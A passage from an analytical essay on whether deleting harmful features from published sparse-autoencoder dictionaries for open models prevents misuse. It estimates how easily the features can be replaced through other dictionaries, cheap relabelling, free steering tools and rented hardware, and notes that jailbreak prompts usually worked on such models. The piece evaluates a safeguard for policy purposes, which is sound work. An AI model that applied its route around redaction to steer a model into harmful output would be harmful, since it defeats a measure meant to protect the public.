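If the deleted feature is one that commonly reappears across dictionaries, the first substitute someone downloads will probably contain it. Otherwise, even eight more dictionaries might not help. Harmful features could be of either kind. A feature for violent crime is more likely to reappear because it represents a topic rather than a spelling. But it may rarely activate on ordinary web text, and the features that reappeared in GPT-2 were active more often than those that didn't, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%.

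A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be meaningful. One of the Pythia features responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activations well. Its counterpart in the other dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A publisher who deletes a feature like the country-name one may remove something that no other dictionary lists separately.

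The 30% figure may be too low for Goodfire's files, because dictionaries trained with a penalty on the size of their entries, as Goodfire's were, overlapped more than the type used for the Llama result. But it may also be too high, since both dictionaries in that experiment had the same training data, and two separate groups would normally use different texts.

More data makes features easier to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee a match. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough random sample leads to the same features as the full data. One condition is that a single set of features is best, apart from the order in which the dictionary lists them. If several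 sets fit equally well, more data can't determine which one a second group will get.

A low overlap therefore does more to hinder research than misuse. Someone who wants a harmful reply can use any direction that produces one, whether or not it matches Goodfire's. A researcher who wants to check a published claim about one feature needs that feature's own vector. Even a match at the 0.7 threshold is only approximate: adding it at strength 1 moves the activation 0.7 in the original direction and

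√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71

in some other direction. If the results differ, the researcher can't tell whether the claim was wrong or the substitute was.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial solution. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Researchers who base their claims on such features depend less on one publisher's file, because others can probably find the same features themselves.

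### Labels and steering software

Replacement labels are cheap. At the rate that EleutherAI estimated for Llama 3.1, $1,300 in API fees for 1.5 million features, labelling all 65,536 features of one Goodfire dictionary would cost

65,536 / 1,500,000 × $1,300 ≈ $57

or, at $8,500 for 1.5 million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about $370. EleutherAI put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000 for the same 1.5 million features, which would have made the Goodfire labels cost nearly $9,000. These figures leave out the cost of running the original model to collect example texts, which for a 70B model could easily exceed the API fees. For that model, though, Neuronpedia has already done the work and lets anyone download the result.

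New labels won't cover every feature. He et al. had GPT-4o score several hundred features from their own type of dictionary and an older type, and checked some by hand. About 10% had no identifiable pattern. That alone could cause a user searching for a deleted topic by name to miss a suitable feature.

Free steering software is available: Neuronpedia's published code includes its steering page, and NNsight lets people change activations on their own machines. When Goodfire closed Ember, customers lost more than a steering tool, including Auto Steer and their saved models, but someone who only wants to steer a model in one direction needs neither. The input and output filters have no public replacement either, but someone who intends misuse is unlikely to want one.

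### Where hardware still gets in the way

Running the model is the hardest part to replace, and the difficulty depends mostly on memory. A server with eight graphics cards of 80 GB each has 640 GB. The weights of some well-known open models take up this much space, in gigabytes:

| Model | Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Four bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 | 70 | 35 |
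| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 | 117 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 | 405 | 203 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 | 671 | 336 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on the server at two bytes per parameter, but it does at one. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits at four bits per parameter, which leaves 140 GB for activations and the conversation. Eight of Nvidia's newer H200 cards, at 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB in total, enough for the 405B model without compression.

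AIwire's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025) explains that Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters at a time. This greatly reduces the compute needed for each token but saves little memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

Renting the hardware costs much less than buying it. Prices vary widely between providers, but at an assumed $3 per card per hour, the server would cost

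8 × $3 × 8 hours = $192

for a working day. Running Kimi K2 at two bytes per parameter would take at least 25 of the 80 GB cards, or four such servers, for $768. If the true price were $10 per card, the single server would still cost only $640 a day. A student might hesitate at these prices, but they would not stop an organised group.

Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of renting hardware. Most software for running very large models is built for speed and gives users no way to read or change activations. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls running DeepSeek-R1 at scale an engineering challenge, and the company needed its own software to train two dictionaries for the model. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Moonshot's model, Goodfire modified an existing high-speed server program. Its *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* reports that the company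 then collected 3 billion activations in one night and could steer the model while it was reasoning.

Such expertise is becoming easier to get from others. The engine that Lin released in August 2026 already runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash for Neuronpedia, and researchers with a US affiliation can use NDIF's machines for free. A misuser also has little need for the largest models. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that gpt-oss-120b comes close to OpenAI's o4-mini in reasoning and runs on a single 80 GB card. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have. Neither is strong by the standards of late 2026, but both are far more capable than the models for which Goodfire first redacted a dictionary.

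Taken together, the replacements cost roughly this much, with rent at the assumed $3 per card per hour:

| Withheld part | Substitute | Already public? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deleted feature | A similar feature in another dictionary | Often, for models up to about 35 billion parameters; Neuronpedia lists no alternative for Llama 3.3 70B | Free, but it may not be there |
| A dictionary for one layer | A new training run | As above | About four hours on a consumer card for a 9B model (Kroonen AI) |
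| Dictionaries for every layer | Many training runs | Yes, for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 and several Qwen models | About 15% of the computing power used to train a 9B model (Google DeepMind) |
| Labels | New ones from a language model | Yes, on Neuronpedia, for many dictionaries | $57 to $370 in API fees for 65,536 features (EleutherAI) |
| Steering service | Neuronpedia's code or NNsight | Yes | Free |
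| Computing power, up to about 120 billion parameters | A home computer or one 80 GB card | For rent | Up to about $70 a day |
| Computing power, 405 billion to a trillion parameters | One server with eight cards, if the model is compressed | For rent | Nearly $600 a day, plus specialist skills |

### The argument from friction

A restriction can be useful even if a determined person can get around it. The argument is that most people who misuse a tool are casual, and a small obstacle will put them off. Hosted services also keep records, which help catch or deter some of the rest. On this view, a publisher who removes features only has to make misuse inconvenient.

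The evidence that most misusers are casual is indirect, since nobody seems to have surveyed people who misuse steering. The chatbot conversations behind Goodfire's harmful features suggest that casual requests for unpleasant material are common, but the people who made them only had to type into a chat window. Someone who has downloaded a 70B model, found the hardware for it and loaded a dictionary is no longer a casual user. The premise therefore supports filters on a public website like Ember much better than it supports deletions from a file that only technical users can use.

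The evidence that small obstacles put people off is mixed. Neuronpedia relabelled Goodfire's 70B dictionary in response to demand, so many people had evidently been waiting for someone else to do the work. But they were presumably mostly researchers and hobbyists, who may not resemble people looking for harmful text. In contrast, after the DialoGPT release, users soon found the missing code online and restored the chatbot's output.

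Withholding features from a dictionary deters misuse only if the alternatives are harder. Jailbreak prompts alone usually worked on the open models in *The Assistant Axis*, so a casual misuser would try a prompt first and never notice that features were missing.

Researchers could test this premise by asking volunteers to make an open model break a harmless rule, such as never mentioning bananas. All the volunteers would get the same model, but some would get a complete dictionary and others a redacted one that lacks the features for bananas. If both groups succeeded equally often within an hour, the deletion would be a very weak deterrent. No publisher of a redacted dictionary seems to have run such a test.

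**Hosted services leave records.** This premise has the best support, since Goodfire and Anthropic could both monitor requests to their steering services. But neither company seems to have described a case in which its steering logs exposed someone misusing the service. Linking records to people also depends on how well accounts identify their users, and people can sign in to Neuronpedia with throwaway accounts.

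Strict rules can reduce what a host learns about how people use the model. If a service blocks too much, people with enough skill will move to a private copy, where nobody keeps a log, and the host's records will mostly cover users who were never a problem.

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that a single public substitute can remove the obstacle for everyone. Suppose three groups each publish a dictionary for the same model, and each has a 90% chance of redacting it well. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is

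0.9³ ≈ 0.73

so more than a quarter of the time, at least one leaves the harmful features in. With ten groups, that would happen about 65% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B already has three publishers, and Neuronpedia lists the two alternatives to Goodfire's dictionary on one page, so finding them takes minutes.

Defenders of friction could point out that Llama 3.3 70B has gone 22 months without a listed alternative. A delay that long might be worth having for a more dangerous model. But the lack of an alternative may also mean that few people wanted the missing features enough to replace them, in which case deleting them prevented little harm.

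Redaction mostly inconveniences honest researchers. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people download a dictionary and ten of them intend to misuse it. Eight of the ten are casual, and the redaction stops half of those, so it prevents four cases of misuse. But 50 of the 990 honest users need a feature that the publisher removed, and have to write an email, wait for an answer or change their plans. Whether preventing four cases of misuse justifies inconveniencing 50 honest users depends on how harmful each case would be. If a public substitute were available, the redaction might prevent almost no misuse, but most of the 50 would still be inconvenienced, because a study of Goodfire's dictionary needs Goodfire's features.
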